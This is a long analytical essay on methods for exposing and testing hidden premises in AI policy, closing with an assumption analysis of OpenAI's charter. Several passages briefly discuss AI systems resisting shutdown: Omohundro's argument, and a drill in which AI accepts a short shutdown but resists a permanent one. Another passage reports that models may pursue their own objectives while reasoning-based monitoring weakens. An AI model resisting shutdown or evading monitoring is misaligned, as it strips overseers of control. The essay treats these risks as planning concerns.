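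Kilmann describes a nine-hour workshop in which twenty specialists in organisational change split into groups for human resources, organisational design and organisational development. Two people from each group then compared the groups' assumptions and concluded that each group assumed the other two had already done their work. The human resources group, for example, assumed that a company already had a healthy culture and a sensible structure. Kilmann offers this as a story, not as scientific evidence, but something similar could easily happen with AI. An alignment researcher may assume that governments will share out the benefits, while an economist designing a way to share them may assume that the AI will do as it is told.

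The workshop also shows a limit of the method. Groups can disagree sharply about what to do while sharing nearly the same idea of who matters. The three groups' lists of stakeholders overlapped by about 95%, and all sixteen stakeholders that Kilmann names are people or human institutions, which was reasonable for a workshop on company performance and morale. To bring out premises about special status, the organisers need at least one group that disagrees with the others about them, such as people who share Singer's view of animals.

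Gass and Harris (2001), in *Strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST)*, say the debate aims for a compromise on assumptions that allows a consensus strategy. Compromise works better for strategies than for facts. If one group expects 10% of jobs to survive and another expects 90%, agreeing on 50% does not improve the forecast. Research may eventually settle that dispute, but it would not settle one between Singer and Williams, so the planning book should record both positions.

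Kilmann also argues that people can make an assumption true by changing what stakeholders are like. He goes too far in saying that any desired conclusion can become true this way, since no effort will make a computer conscious if computers cannot be. But his point does apply to the premise that people will stay in charge, because that depends partly on what people do.

### Ulrich's boundary questions

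A boundary judgement is a decision, often unnoticed, about whose interests and which facts an analysis takes into account. In a 1983 book, Werner Ulrich developed critical systems heuristics, a method for examining such judgements. He built on the work of the systems theorist C. West Churchman, who wanted planners to keep widening their view of a problem. Ulrich thought that no view could include everything, so planners should concentrate on being open about what they leave out.

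Ulrich and Reynolds (2010), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, arrange the method's twelve questions in four groups. In simplified form, they ask about the following:

| Group | Role | Concern | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | What is the purpose? | What counts as improvement? |
| Control | Who decides? | What resources do they control? | What lies outside their control? |
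| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | What expertise is relevant? | What is supposed to guarantee success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for those affected but not involved? | How can those affected free themselves from the planners' outlook? | How can people reconcile different worldviews? |

Planners answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. Ulrich and Reynolds recommend that beginners start with "ought" because groups find it easier to talk about their hopes, and the answers give them an open standard for judging the present situation.

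A difference between the two answers often reveals an assumption. The ministry measures improvement by the employment rate. If asked what the measure ought to be, the officials might choose people's income, or their influence over how the country is run. They would then see that they had used employment as a stand-in for both, which works only as long as people get their income and influence mainly from jobs.

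The questions about control cover more than the draft plan's use of the word. The boards formally make the decisions, but the companies that run the AI systems may make them in practice. Ulrich and Reynolds also think that something important should remain outside the decision-makers' control, to keep them accountable. If AI systems prepare all the evidence that the boards, the courts and the newspapers see, very little remains outside the decision-makers' control.

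The question about guarantees helps identify false assurances. i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) gives expert consensus, political support and stakeholder involvement as examples of guarantees. Ulrich and Reynolds warn of "false guarantors", such as experts whose knowledge is incomplete or who do not allow for uncertainty. A person who has to approve an AI system's decisions could become a false guarantor if the decisions arrive too quickly to read.

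The method produces two maps, one of the boundaries as they are and one of the boundaries as people think they should be. Ulrich and Reynolds stress that the aim is to expose and review boundary judgements, not to fix them for good. The method therefore doesn't determine which boundary the ministry should choose, and it helps little with factual questions such as how soon AI will replace clerks.

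### Who speaks for those affected but not involved?

Ulrich and Reynolds use the term "witness" for a person who represents those affected but not involved. One of their projects concerned the Makushi, an indigenous people in Guyana whose lives depend on decisions about land, timber and fish that others often make without them. The Makushi could speak for themselves once somebody included them, but the question as worded in BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics* also covers those who can't, "including future generations and non-human nature". Ulrich and Reynolds add that planners should ask on what basis a witness claims to represent anyone.

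For animals, a witness can rely on evidence. Nobody can ask a hen what it thinks of an automated farm, but a scientist can study its injuries and which conditions it prefers when given a choice. The witness still has to interpret the evidence using human ideas, as Horowitz did when she designed a smell test for dogs.

Future people leave no evidence of this kind, since they do not exist yet. A witness can reasonably guess that they will want health, safety and some say in how they live, but it is harder to know who they will be. A witness who speaks for "future generations" usually imagines people much like those alive today, and so may bring back the premise that *Homo sapiens* will remain the bearer of civilisation. Some descendants could have brain implants or be uploaded minds, with needs that a present-day witness would not think of.

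Unlike animals, an AI system can produce fluent statements about its interests, but these are poor evidence because its developers can train it to claim or deny feelings. The developers are doubtful witnesses too, since they would lose money if their product turned out to need protection. An independent researcher would have less of a conflict of interest but no accepted test for consciousness. At present, such a witness could at most explain how a policy would harm AI systems if they were sentient, and how likely that sentience seems.

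For most AI policies, the "is" answer for animals and digital minds is probably "nobody". The ministry can record that answer without conceding that the situation is wrong. An official who puts humans first may say that nobody *ought* to speak for digital minds until there is better evidence that they exist, and can defend this as a judgement about priorities. An impartial colleague may reply that by then it could be too late for the first digital minds. The question stops either of them from presenting an incomplete list of affected parties as complete, though it doesn't settle their dispute.

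Even Ulrich and Reynolds, who set out the method, can slip back into a human-centred frame. To explain legitimacy, they ask how a plan looks within "wider spheres of human interests", and they mention non-human nature as a possible victim only a few lines later.

### Looking back from an imagined future

The three procedures so far start from the present, where wages, elections and human officials look too ordinary to mention. *Proleptic Epistemology for Societal Impacts of AGI*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes looking at the present from the future instead. "Prolepsis" means treating something in the future as if it had already happened. Analysts assume that some future state is real, then look back and examine what becomes visible about the present. They do not have to predict that this future will occur, because their aim is to learn about today.

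The officials could imagine that it is 2060, that their government no longer needs citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and ask what seems strange about 2026. They might notice how much government revenue came from wages, that hardly anyone thought of a strike as a safeguard for democracy, or that constitutions protected the right to vote but not the conditions that gave governments a reason to respect it. Each observation identifies something the officials had assumed was permanent. Kulveit and colleagues thought people overlook society's dependence on human labour because they have never seen a society without that dependence, and the exercise helps analysts imagine one.

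The method produces a list of present conditions that people had taken for granted. The paper applies it to power structures, labour, popular sovereignty and political agency. The paper argues that forecasters treat problems in these four areas as separate risks, but that in retrospect they look like stages of one process in which governments stop needing the people they govern. A ministry that had one team study jobs and another study elections might miss this connection.

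The paper also makes the stronger, but doubtful, claim that no improvement in method can overcome the limits of forecasting and scenario analysis. Sarma and colleagues agree that most AGI forecasts concern what AI will be able to do and fewer concern changes in society. But they see scenario planning, simulation and even science fiction as ways to think about sharp breaks with the past, and point out that novelists explored cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed. A good novel set in 2060 can also make 2026 look strange. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends a humble form of looking ahead, restricted to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and society.

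Looking back has its own weakness, because much of the answer depends on which future analysts imagine. Those who assume that people have become dispensable will see the present as steps towards that. They can reduce the problem by repeating the exercise with different futures. If people still have control in 2060, the odd thing about 2026 might be how many experts expected humanity to lose it. If everyone in 2060 accepts that some machines are sentient, the odd thing might be that companies deleted AI systems without asking whether it mattered. A condition that looks strange from several futures deserves more attention than one that looks strange from only one.

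### Two aids to wording

Some premises are hidden in familiar words, and a writer can find these without help. One way is to write a single draft without the words "human-level", "we" and "control". The ministry official would have to replace the original sentence with something like "When AI can do most clerical work for less than a clerk's salary, parliament will appoint boards with the power to shut down any AI system in public services, and the ministry will pay to retrain the clerks."

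The new sentence is clumsier but much easier to question. It covers only public services, so the official has to decide what to do about private companies. It also shows that "control" meant the power to shut a system down. That is different from steering the system, and a board might not dare to shut it down once hospitals depended on it.

The ban can also clarify a careful sentence. *From AGI to ASI* concludes, with a small reservation, that AI progress is unlikely to "stall exactly at human-level intelligence" if it gets that far. If we replace "human-level" with the report's own threshold, the claim becomes that AI is unlikely to match the median person at most intellectual work and then stop improving. That still seems right, but the new wording makes it easier to see that AI could pass the median person and still stall well below the best experts.

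Removing "human-level" can also help writers notice neglected futures. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticised the assumption that only humanlike AGI could radically transform society. A writer who has to name an ability and its effect, instead of a human level, is more likely to think of a narrow system that does one thing extremely well.

The other aid is to replace the word "human" with either a named group or a function.

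| Original | With a named group | With a function |
|---|---|---|
| A human must approve every air strike. | An air force officer must approve every air strike. | Someone whom a court can punish must approve every air strike. |
| AI should follow human values. | AI should follow the values of its paying customers. | AI should follow values that survive informed criticism. |
| AI must not harm humans. | AI must not harm this country's citizens. | AI must not harm anyone who can suffer. |

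Replacing "human" with a named group often shows that the word was too broad, because few policies serve or consult everyone. Replacing it with a function shows why the writer mentioned humans at all. If the writer is happy with "someone whom a court can punish", the concern was accountability, and a human whom no court could reach would not satisfy it. In the last row, a writer may object that the new version protects hens but not a permanently unconscious patient. The objection shows that the writer values humans as such, a commitment the writer can now state and defend.

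Both aids fail if the writer just swaps in a synonym, such as "expert-level" for "human-level". They also can't reveal a premise that doesn't show in the wording. For example, the claim that society's "checks and balances" will stop AI from taking over contains none of the banned words, but it assumes that those institutions will last. Writers can restore the ordinary words afterwards, since readers may need them.

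### Which procedure finds which premises?

No single procedure is best at finding premises of centrality, permanence and special status alike.

| Procedure | Finds best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | Premises of permanence that a conclusion openly depends on | Value commitments, and anything the whole team believes |
| Strategic assumption surfacing and testing | Premises about how people, institutions and AI will behave | Stakeholders whom no group thinks of |
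| Boundary questions | Premises of special status, especially about whose interests count | Mistaken forecasts |
| Proleptic epistemology | Premises of permanence that seem too ordinary to state | Premises built into the imagined future |
| Aids to wording | Premises of centrality, especially human level as a measure | Premises that use none of the chosen words |

Two of the nine premises need particular care. The easiest way to find the belief that AI's conduct will revolve around people is to list AI systems as stakeholders and ask what must be true of them. A key assumptions check would probably miss the belief that machines can't be conscious, because it rarely appears in a plan for jobs or regulation. That belief comes out when somebody asks who represents digital minds and a colleague answers that no such minds can exist.

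The procedures also differ in how early a team can use them. The key assumptions check and strategic assumption surfacing both need a conclusion or a plan to work on, while the boundary questions, the look back from the future and the aids to wording need only a question. A team that has not started its analysis could therefore begin with those three, then write down the conclusion it expects to reach and check the assumptions behind it before working through the evidence.

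## How can an assumption be tested once it is stated?

Once the labour ministry has written down its premises, it can sort them into factual claims, value commitments and starting points, each of which needs a different test. Officials should check a factual claim, such as "Retrained workers will find paid jobs", against evidence, preferably from occupations where AI already does good work cheaply. They can test a value commitment, such as "Only people's interests count", by asking whether it fits their other moral judgements and whether they accept its consequences. They can test a starting point, such as "human level", by replacing it with another, such as the price of an hour's clerical work, and seeing whether the plan changes.

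Some assumptions need to be split into parts before they can be tested. "People should keep control of AI because they will use it more wisely" combines a value judgment with a forecast. Evidence about how people and AI systems make decisions bears on the forecast. But someone who thinks people are entitled to govern themselves, wisely or not, would want them in control whatever the evidence showed.

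Gathering evidence can take months, so it makes sense to find out first whether the argument needs the premise at all.

### Denying a premise and rerunning the argument

1. Write the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion.
2. Replace one premise with its denial and leave the others alone.
3. Ask whether the conclusion still follows, or whether the plan would still be the best one.
4. Restore the premise and repeat the exercise with the next.

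One test is to negate the assumption and check whether the conclusion still holds. If it does, the conclusion did not depend on that assumption. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) use nearly the same test in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a RAND manual. They call an assumption important if negating it would lead to significant changes in an organisation's plans. The US Army, for example, assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, and had spent a great deal preparing to do so. But it could have fought alone without changing its plan, so the assumption was not important in this sense. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would work, and the plan was in serious trouble if they didn't. Dewar and colleagues list nine assumptions as examples, and think only the unstated ones were arguably important.

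The conclusion that a superintelligence would be dangerous can also survive the test. A superintelligence that did not hate people could still try to stop them from switching it off, for the reason Omohundro gave.

A premise can be false in several ways, and the result of a test may depend on which one the analyst picks. "People will keep final control" would be false if AI systems seized control, if institutions came to depend on AI so heavily that nobody could overrule it, or if a few people controlled all the systems. A plan to build better off-switches might work in the first case, would do little in the second, and might just give those few people more power in the third.

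Denying premises one at a time can also hide their importance when each is enough to support the conclusion. For example, a policy might leave out AI welfare on the grounds that no machine can be sentient and that machines' interests would not matter anyway. If analysts deny only one of these premises, the other still supports the omission, so neither seems to matter. The omission loses its support only when both are denied. Analysts should therefore deny such premises together.

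The test shows how much depends on a premise, but not how likely the premise is to be false. As the choice between policies X and Y showed, a decision might be reversed if a premise were known to be false, but the chance that it is false may be too small to change the decision.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND's method goes on to ask what to do about a premise that is load-bearing and might fail. The researchers developed it for Army planning up to 30 years ahead, because extrapolating from trends works badly in very uncertain times. Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the five steps with a dinner for two on a restaurant's patio:

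1. **Find the load-bearing assumptions.** The guest is free on Friday, the car works, and the weather is good.
2. **Find which of them are vulnerable.** An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period of the plan. If the car has been giving trouble, it may break down.
3. **Choose signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption getting weaker, such as a forecast of rain.
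4. **Take shaping actions.** These help to make the assumption come true, or occasionally to make it fail. Repairing the car is a shaping action.
5. **Take hedging actions.** These prepare for the assumption's failure. Asking a neighbour on Thursday whether the car next door will be free on Friday is a hedging action.

For the second step, planners have to think about what *could* happen, which is hard because they tend to drift back to what they expect. Dewar and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking experts to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's role in it. Sixteen people began the exercise and fourteen finished all three rounds. Their questions showed what they thought might have changed. Nobody asked whether the sun still came up, but people did ask whether the United States was still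 the world's policeman.

The ministry could do the same for 2056. An official who asks "Do most adults still work for pay?" identifies a vulnerable assumption without predicting that it will fail.

A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues found the first requirement harder to meet. For example, if the United Nations ended one conflict, that would hardly prove it had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and even several such cases might not prove it.

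For "people keep final control", the ministry could use this signpost: *in an unannounced drill, a vital public service cannot run for 72 hours with its AI systems switched off.* If hospitals had to turn the AI back on after a day, that would be fairly clear evidence that the oversight board had lost the practical power to shut it down, whatever the law said. The staff running the drill should not depend on the AI's reports, and neither the companies nor the hospitals should be able to prepare for it. A successful drill would be weaker evidence, because an AI system might accept a short shutdown and resist a permanent one. This assumption therefore needs several signposts, as Dewar and colleagues expect most assumptions will.

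Shaping actions could include training enough staff to run each service without AI and refusing contracts that would prevent this. Hedging is harder. Shares in AI companies might protect citizens if wages disappeared, but the shares would be worthless if nobody could make the companies honour them. A hedge against losing control altogether has to work when people can no longer enforce anything. Successful alignment might be such a hedge, since an AI that cared about people would not need to be forced to treat them well.

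Dewar and colleagues also give a rule for deciding when to act. Planners can wait if a warning will come early enough for the action to take effect or, when there will be no warning, if they can act quickly enough after the assumption has failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now. Nurses take years to train, so a failed drill would come too late for a hospital that had already lost its staff. The ministry should start training them before the signpost appears.

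Planners sometimes welcome the failure of an assumption, though they usually see it as bad news. In the Army's workshop, one group imagined a future in which the Army no longer played the main part in keeping the world stable and had taken on more work at home. The group preferred this future to the present and looked for ways to bring it about. A successionist might do the same with the premise that people will keep control. To decide whether to protect an assumption or help it fail, planners need a way to judge whether the present arrangement is worth keeping.

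### The reversal tests

People often prefer what they have because they have it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey that offered California electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep their less reliable service, and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Bostrom and Ord call such a preference "status quo bias" when it is a mistake.

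The reversal test is meant to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would do more harm than good, the next question is whether decreasing it would be better. If they think it wouldn't, they should explain why the present amount can't be improved. Without a good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. A quantity that can take many values usually has few "local optima", points from which a small change in either direction makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the present amount were one of them.

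Bostrom and Ord mainly discuss human intelligence, but they also apply the test to what the US President's Council on Bioethics wrote about longer lives in a report on biotechnology. The council had many doubts about extending human life, but it also said that it would not favour shortening life and did not consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord object that if the council thought both changes would be bad, it should have argued for the present lifespan. Anyone who wants to keep humanity in its present form faces similar questions about memory, health and the need for sleep.

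The double reversal test adds a story in which a chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists offer a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and people accept it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were at the start. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. If the higher intelligence is welcome then, it is hard to see why it would have been bad had the water never been poisoned.

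We can apply both tests to humanity's position as well as its form. Suppose someone doesn't want AI to make a larger share of public decisions than it does today. If they would prefer a smaller share, they pass the simple test. If they think today's share is exactly right, they need to explain why, especially if they thought the same in 2023, when the share was smaller.

To apply the double test to AI's role, suppose that a solar storm destroys many data centres. To keep up with its cases, the government lets the remaining AI systems decide some of them without a human signature. Once the data centres are rebuilt, AI will decide more cases than before the storm unless the government requires those signatures again. Doing so seems quite sensible, unlike poisoning the water. The double test therefore strongly supports a safe increase in intelligence but gives little support to a larger role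 for AI.

Bostrom and Ord designed the tests for quantities that vary continuously, and say that the simple test is less decisive about very large changes. The share of decisions made by AI varies continuously, but whether people can take those decisions back is closer to a yes-or-no matter, and replacing humanity would be as large a change as there could be. So a successionist can't use the reversal test to show that people who oppose replacement are merely biased. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that even Bostrom and Ord overestimate the range of cases in which the test is useful.

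### Three reasons for keeping what exists

Change is itself disruptive. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might not be worth it, because clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit and nobody would gain much. They add that such disruption happens once, while the benefits of a real improvement last. That is a good answer about rewriting school curricula, but a poor one if the change kills or impoverishes people who are alive now, because they would suffer the harm and never see the benefits.

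Risk is another reason to keep things as they are, since a change that could improve the present might also make it much worse. Bostrom and Ord answer that the unknown includes good surprises too. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen science, music or poetry. The example is less encouraging for anyone wondering whether to make way for a successor, because *Australopithecus* is extinct. Bostrom and Ord are right that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the present, but it does if a bad result would be permanent and a good one could wait. Losing control of AI might well be permanent. Waiting is also risky, because greater intelligence could help people prevent other disasters.

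Janhonen suggests in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that the tendency to keep things as they are probably has some lasting adaptive value. It may be a useful default when people know little, but our ancestors never had to decide how much authority to give a machine.

The deepest reason is attachment. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that a bias towards the status quo can be fully rational. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Bible, Job's children die and God later gives him ten more. Nobody thinks this makes up for the loss, because Job loved those particular children and not just their good qualities.

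Someone who uses Cohen's principle can pass the reversal test without claiming that humanity is at an optimum. Changing human intelligence in either direction might destroy existing ways of life, and that counts against both changes. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reason to preserve may be weaker than the reasons to change. The principle also applies only to valuable things, so it could justify keeping human friendship or the world's languages, but not dementia.

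People attached to the same thing may disagree about what would preserve it. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes Ord as writing that humanity's full potential would likely involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Someone who loves humanity for its curiosity or kindness might welcome this if the new beings had more of both, but someone who loves the human beings and customs that exist now has more to lose.

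### The substitution test

The substitution test checks whether a stated reason for putting humans first still holds when an alien, an uploaded person or an animal takes the human's place. In this table the alien is intelligent and the animal is a hen.

| Reason for giving someone priority | Alien | Uploaded person | Hen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They can suffer." | If it can suffer | If it can suffer | Yes |
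| "They can plan their own lives." | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| "They share our history." | No | Yes | Barely |
| "They are human." | No | Disputed | No |

A reason that holds for the alien cannot justify putting humans before aliens. It would also hold for any AI that had the quality in question. Somebody who says that people should control AI because people can plan their own lives therefore has to give some weight to an AI that can do the same, or find another reason. The ability to plan one's own life also leaves out newborn babies, which few people who offer this reason want. Repeatedly changing the reason to shut out unwelcome beings is a sign of what Hayward called chauvinism.

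The test is common in arguments about animal research. If people may experiment on mice because mice are less advanced, more advanced aliens could apparently experiment on people. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) answers that a moral alien civilisation would not experiment on a moral species. This is a fair reply, but it replaces intelligence with moral agency, the ability to act on moral reasons. The new reason also needs testing, and babies do not yet have moral agency either.

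Someone who wants to keep the future human may care about human beings as such, or about a kind of life that others could also live. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes a "Shakespeare test", which asks whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare's works. An uploaded person could pass this test, and so perhaps could an AI that knew love and jealousy, although the test seems to be a plea for humanity. Whether a person would be satisfied with that outcome shows which of the two they care about.

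Defenders of human loyalty can accept every answer in the table and still deny that they are prejudiced. The post *why i am not a successionist* concedes that a definition of value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify, but says that this misses the crux. It opposes succession out of a preference for "my own kind", and rejects replacing family members with smarter, kinder and happier people. Like Williams's loyalty to humanity, this reason depends on who is acting.

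A reason based on loyalty needs a different substitution, in which we replace the person who acts. If humans may side with humans, may aliens side with aliens, and a sentient AI with other AIs? A consistent loyalist should probably say yes. The loyalist can still fight for the human side, but can't complain that an AI does wrong merely by favouring its own kind. Some people will accept this, but others will realise that they wanted a rule that binds everyone, which loyalty can't provide.

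The substitution test can't settle whether Singer or Williams is right, because it depends on the premise they disagree about, that a good reason should hold whoever is involved. It can still show which kind of reason a person is relying on.

### How premises combine

Premises that each look safe may be much less safe together. Suppose the ministry's plan for oversight needs five things to be true: the boards have the legal power to shut AI systems down, their members understand the systems, public services can run without them, the companies obey, and the systems do not mislead anyone. The officials give each a probability of 0.9. If the five are independent, so that the truth of one makes no difference to the others, the probability that all are true is

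$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

The officials might be confident about every line of the plan and still have only a 59% chance of getting everything it needs.

If five premises each have a 0.9 probability of being true but are not independent, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Out of 100 equally likely futures, each premise is false in 10. If all five are false in the same 10 futures, all five are true in the other 90. If no two are false in the same future, one premise is false in each of 5 × 10 = 50 futures, and all five are true in the other 50.

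The five premises about oversight probably tend to fail together. A sudden jump in what AI can do might make the systems harder to understand, harder to do without and better at misleading people. The true figure may therefore be above 0.59. But this makes backup plans less reliable, because the event that defeats the main plan may defeat the backup too. If the ministry would pay for its backup by taxing wages, the backup will fail just when wages disappear.

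Other pairs of premises tend to fail in different futures. A plan might assume both that AI will be cheap enough for everyone to use and that it will be expensive enough for employers to keep hiring people. Anything that makes one of these more likely makes the other less likely, so the probability that both are true is lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

Analysts can allow for such connections by estimating each premise on the supposition that the earlier ones are true. If the first has a probability of 0.9 and each of the other four has a probability of 0.97 given those before it, the result is

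$$0.9 \times 0.97^4 \approx 0.80$$

These figures give the probability that all the premises are true. The probability of the conclusion may be different, because people might keep control of AI for reasons the plan never mentioned. The list should also contain only premises that the argument needs. If the officials found they could do without two of the five, the figure for independent premises would rise to about 0.73. A critic can make almost any argument look weak by dividing its premises into small pieces and giving each piece a probability of 0.9, although the pieces of a likely premise should be more likely than the whole. Value commitments are better left out of the multiplication. The officials can instead repeat the calculation for each set of values and see whether the choice of plan changes.

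Checking every combination of premises by hand quickly becomes too much work. Five true-or-false premises have 32 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a computer method that builds partly on assumption-based planning. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that the method runs models hundreds or thousands of times to test how a plan performs in many plausible futures. But the runs can vary only what the model allows to vary, so if people earn wages in every version of the model, a million runs will not show what happens when wages stop.

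## What does the procedure look like on a real text?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out its purpose in a charter short enough to examine phrase by phrase. Suppose a government gives an analyst the charter's mission and its definition of AGI, and asks how to achieve the mission. The premises behind the text may be reasonable, but they would harm the analyst's report if they determined its conclusions without anyone noticing.

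### The wording and its later changes

OpenAI published the charter in April 2018. It gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted this definition. The undated official page had the same wording in June 2026.

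OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops economic value but keeps the comparison with people. In April, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeated the mission without defining AGI and listed five newer principles, such as "universal prosperity". Desmarais (2026) compared these principles with the charter in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and found less concern with AGI. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was reasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) also quotes him calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

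OpenAI's tax filings show a change that matters more to the analyst. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the filing for 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity", with benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, has only the charter's mission, without the definition. A policy that gave one person a billion dollars and everyone else one dollar would benefit all of humanity without spreading the benefits evenly, though OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal. The charter does promise "broadly distributed benefits" under a separate heading, so the analyst should add that promise to the brief.

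The charter's definition of AGI is still the best of these for a brief, because an observer could at least roughly check whether a system met it, which would be impossible if AGI were defined as a spiritual concept.

### Eight premises

To find the premises, the analyst asks what would have to be true for each phrase to make sense, and then who is missing from the text.

The phrase "outperform humans" makes people the standard of comparison. This starting point suits a study of jobs, because employers choose between people and machines, but it suits a study of danger less well. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls machine intelligence "not directly comparable to human intelligence" and argues that AI can become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match all of them.

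Economic value, which determines what work counts, is also a starting point, and it changes. If machines translate letters for almost nothing, translation may become a tiny part of the economy, and more of the remaining valuable work will be whatever machines do badly. AGI could then seem to get further away as AI improved. The analyst can prevent this by using a fixed list of the paid work that people did in 2018. Measuring the *benefits* of AGI by economic value too would be a worse mistake. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, it worried about an economy that grows "without resulting in improvements to human lives".

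The mission also depends on a forecast that somebody will build AGI. That forecast seems fairly safe after the results of 2026, although governments or companies could still decide against building AGI.

The word "ensure" depends on a less secure forecast, that somebody will be able to change what AGI does when things go wrong. Yet the definition requires the systems to be "highly autonomous". Similarly, a manager can give an employee a lot of freedom and still be in charge, but only while the manager can overrule or dismiss the employee. Pachocki expects that some AI agents will pursue their own objectives. He also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, which is its main way of monitoring them.

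"Humanity" appears in the text as a single beneficiary. Whether people's interests coincide is a factual question, and they often don't. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, after the reorganisation of October 2025 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Shareholders may gain from high prices at users' expense. The Foundation controls the company and shares its mission, but according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Humanity also has no way to make a single choice. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed that people around the world should democratically decide the limits for AI, but conceded, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism".

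"All" rests on the factual premise that a benefit can be given to everyone, which is true of some benefits, such as the eradication of a disease, but not of others. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". If a landlord and a tenant both have one, each may save the cost of a lawyer, but they cannot both gain a bargaining advantage. Some people would also use theirs to hurt others. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* warns against a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm thousands or millions of people.

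The text mentions only humanity as a beneficiary, which is compatible with concern for animals. But an analyst who treats benefit to humanity as the only measure of success must assume that no one else's interests are at stake. Animals have interests that AI could affect, so this assumption can be defended only as a value judgment that those interests don't count here. For AI systems, it is also an open factual question whether any of them will be sentient.

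Finally, "all of humanity" includes people whose work nobody needs any more. The mission therefore depends on the value commitment that being human is enough to have a claim to the benefits.

### Rating the premises

In the table, importance is how much the analyst's advice would change without the premise, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (almost completely). Certainty runs from 1 (a toss-up) to 5 (almost no doubt). As on Kilmann's scale, a premise that is clearly false also counts as certain. For a starting point, certainty means confidence about whether it suits the purpose. For a value, it means confidence in accepting or rejecting it after hearing the objections. The author's ratings are illustrative, and another analyst could defend different ones.

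| Premise | Kind | Provisional judgement | Importance | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are the comparison class. | Starting point | Suits a study of jobs | 2 | 4 |
| Economic value is the measure. | Starting point | Suits the definition, not the benefits | 3 | 4 |
| Somebody will build AGI. | Fact | Probably true | 4 | 4 |
| **Somebody will be able to steer AGI.** | Fact | Open | **5** | **2** |
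| "Humanity" is a single beneficiary. | Fact | False | 4 | 5 |
| A benefit can be given to everyone. | Fact | True of some benefits | 4 | 4 |
| **No one else's interests are at stake.** | Value, partly resting on fact | Open | **4** | **1** |
| Being human is enough to have a claim. | Value | Accept | 5 | 5 |

The premise about a single beneficiary is false as written, and the analyst doesn't need research to fix it. The report should name the groups that would gain or lose. The two premises in bold are important and uncertain, so the analyst reruns the brief without each of them in turn.

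### Denying the two uncertain premises

A denial has to be specific to be useful. To deny the premise about steering, the analyst supposes that once AGI exists, no person or institution can change what the most capable AI systems do. To deny the premise about other interests, the analyst supposes that people, animals and any sentient AI systems all count.

| | Brief as written | If nobody can steer AGI | If other interests count |
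|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | How can everyone share in the benefits of AGI? | What must people settle before anyone builds AGI, and should anyone build it? | Who else would AGI affect, and who can speak for them? |
| **Scenarios** | Wide sharing, or capture by a few companies or countries | Also AI that is kind by its own choice, AI that is indifferent to people, and a halt before AGI | Also human prosperity alongside suffering machines or larger factory farms |
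| **Options** | Cheap access to AI, taxes on its profits, payments to citizens | Add limits on capability; drop measures that people would have to enforce after AGI | Add research on AI sentience and welfare rules for animals and machines |
| **Measures of success** | Income, health and access to AI in every country | Add people's ability to reverse a bad decision | Add the welfare of animals and sentient AI |
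| **What does not change** | – | The conflicts between groups of people, and the value of AI that people can still direct | The effects on people, and the forecast of when AGI will arrive |

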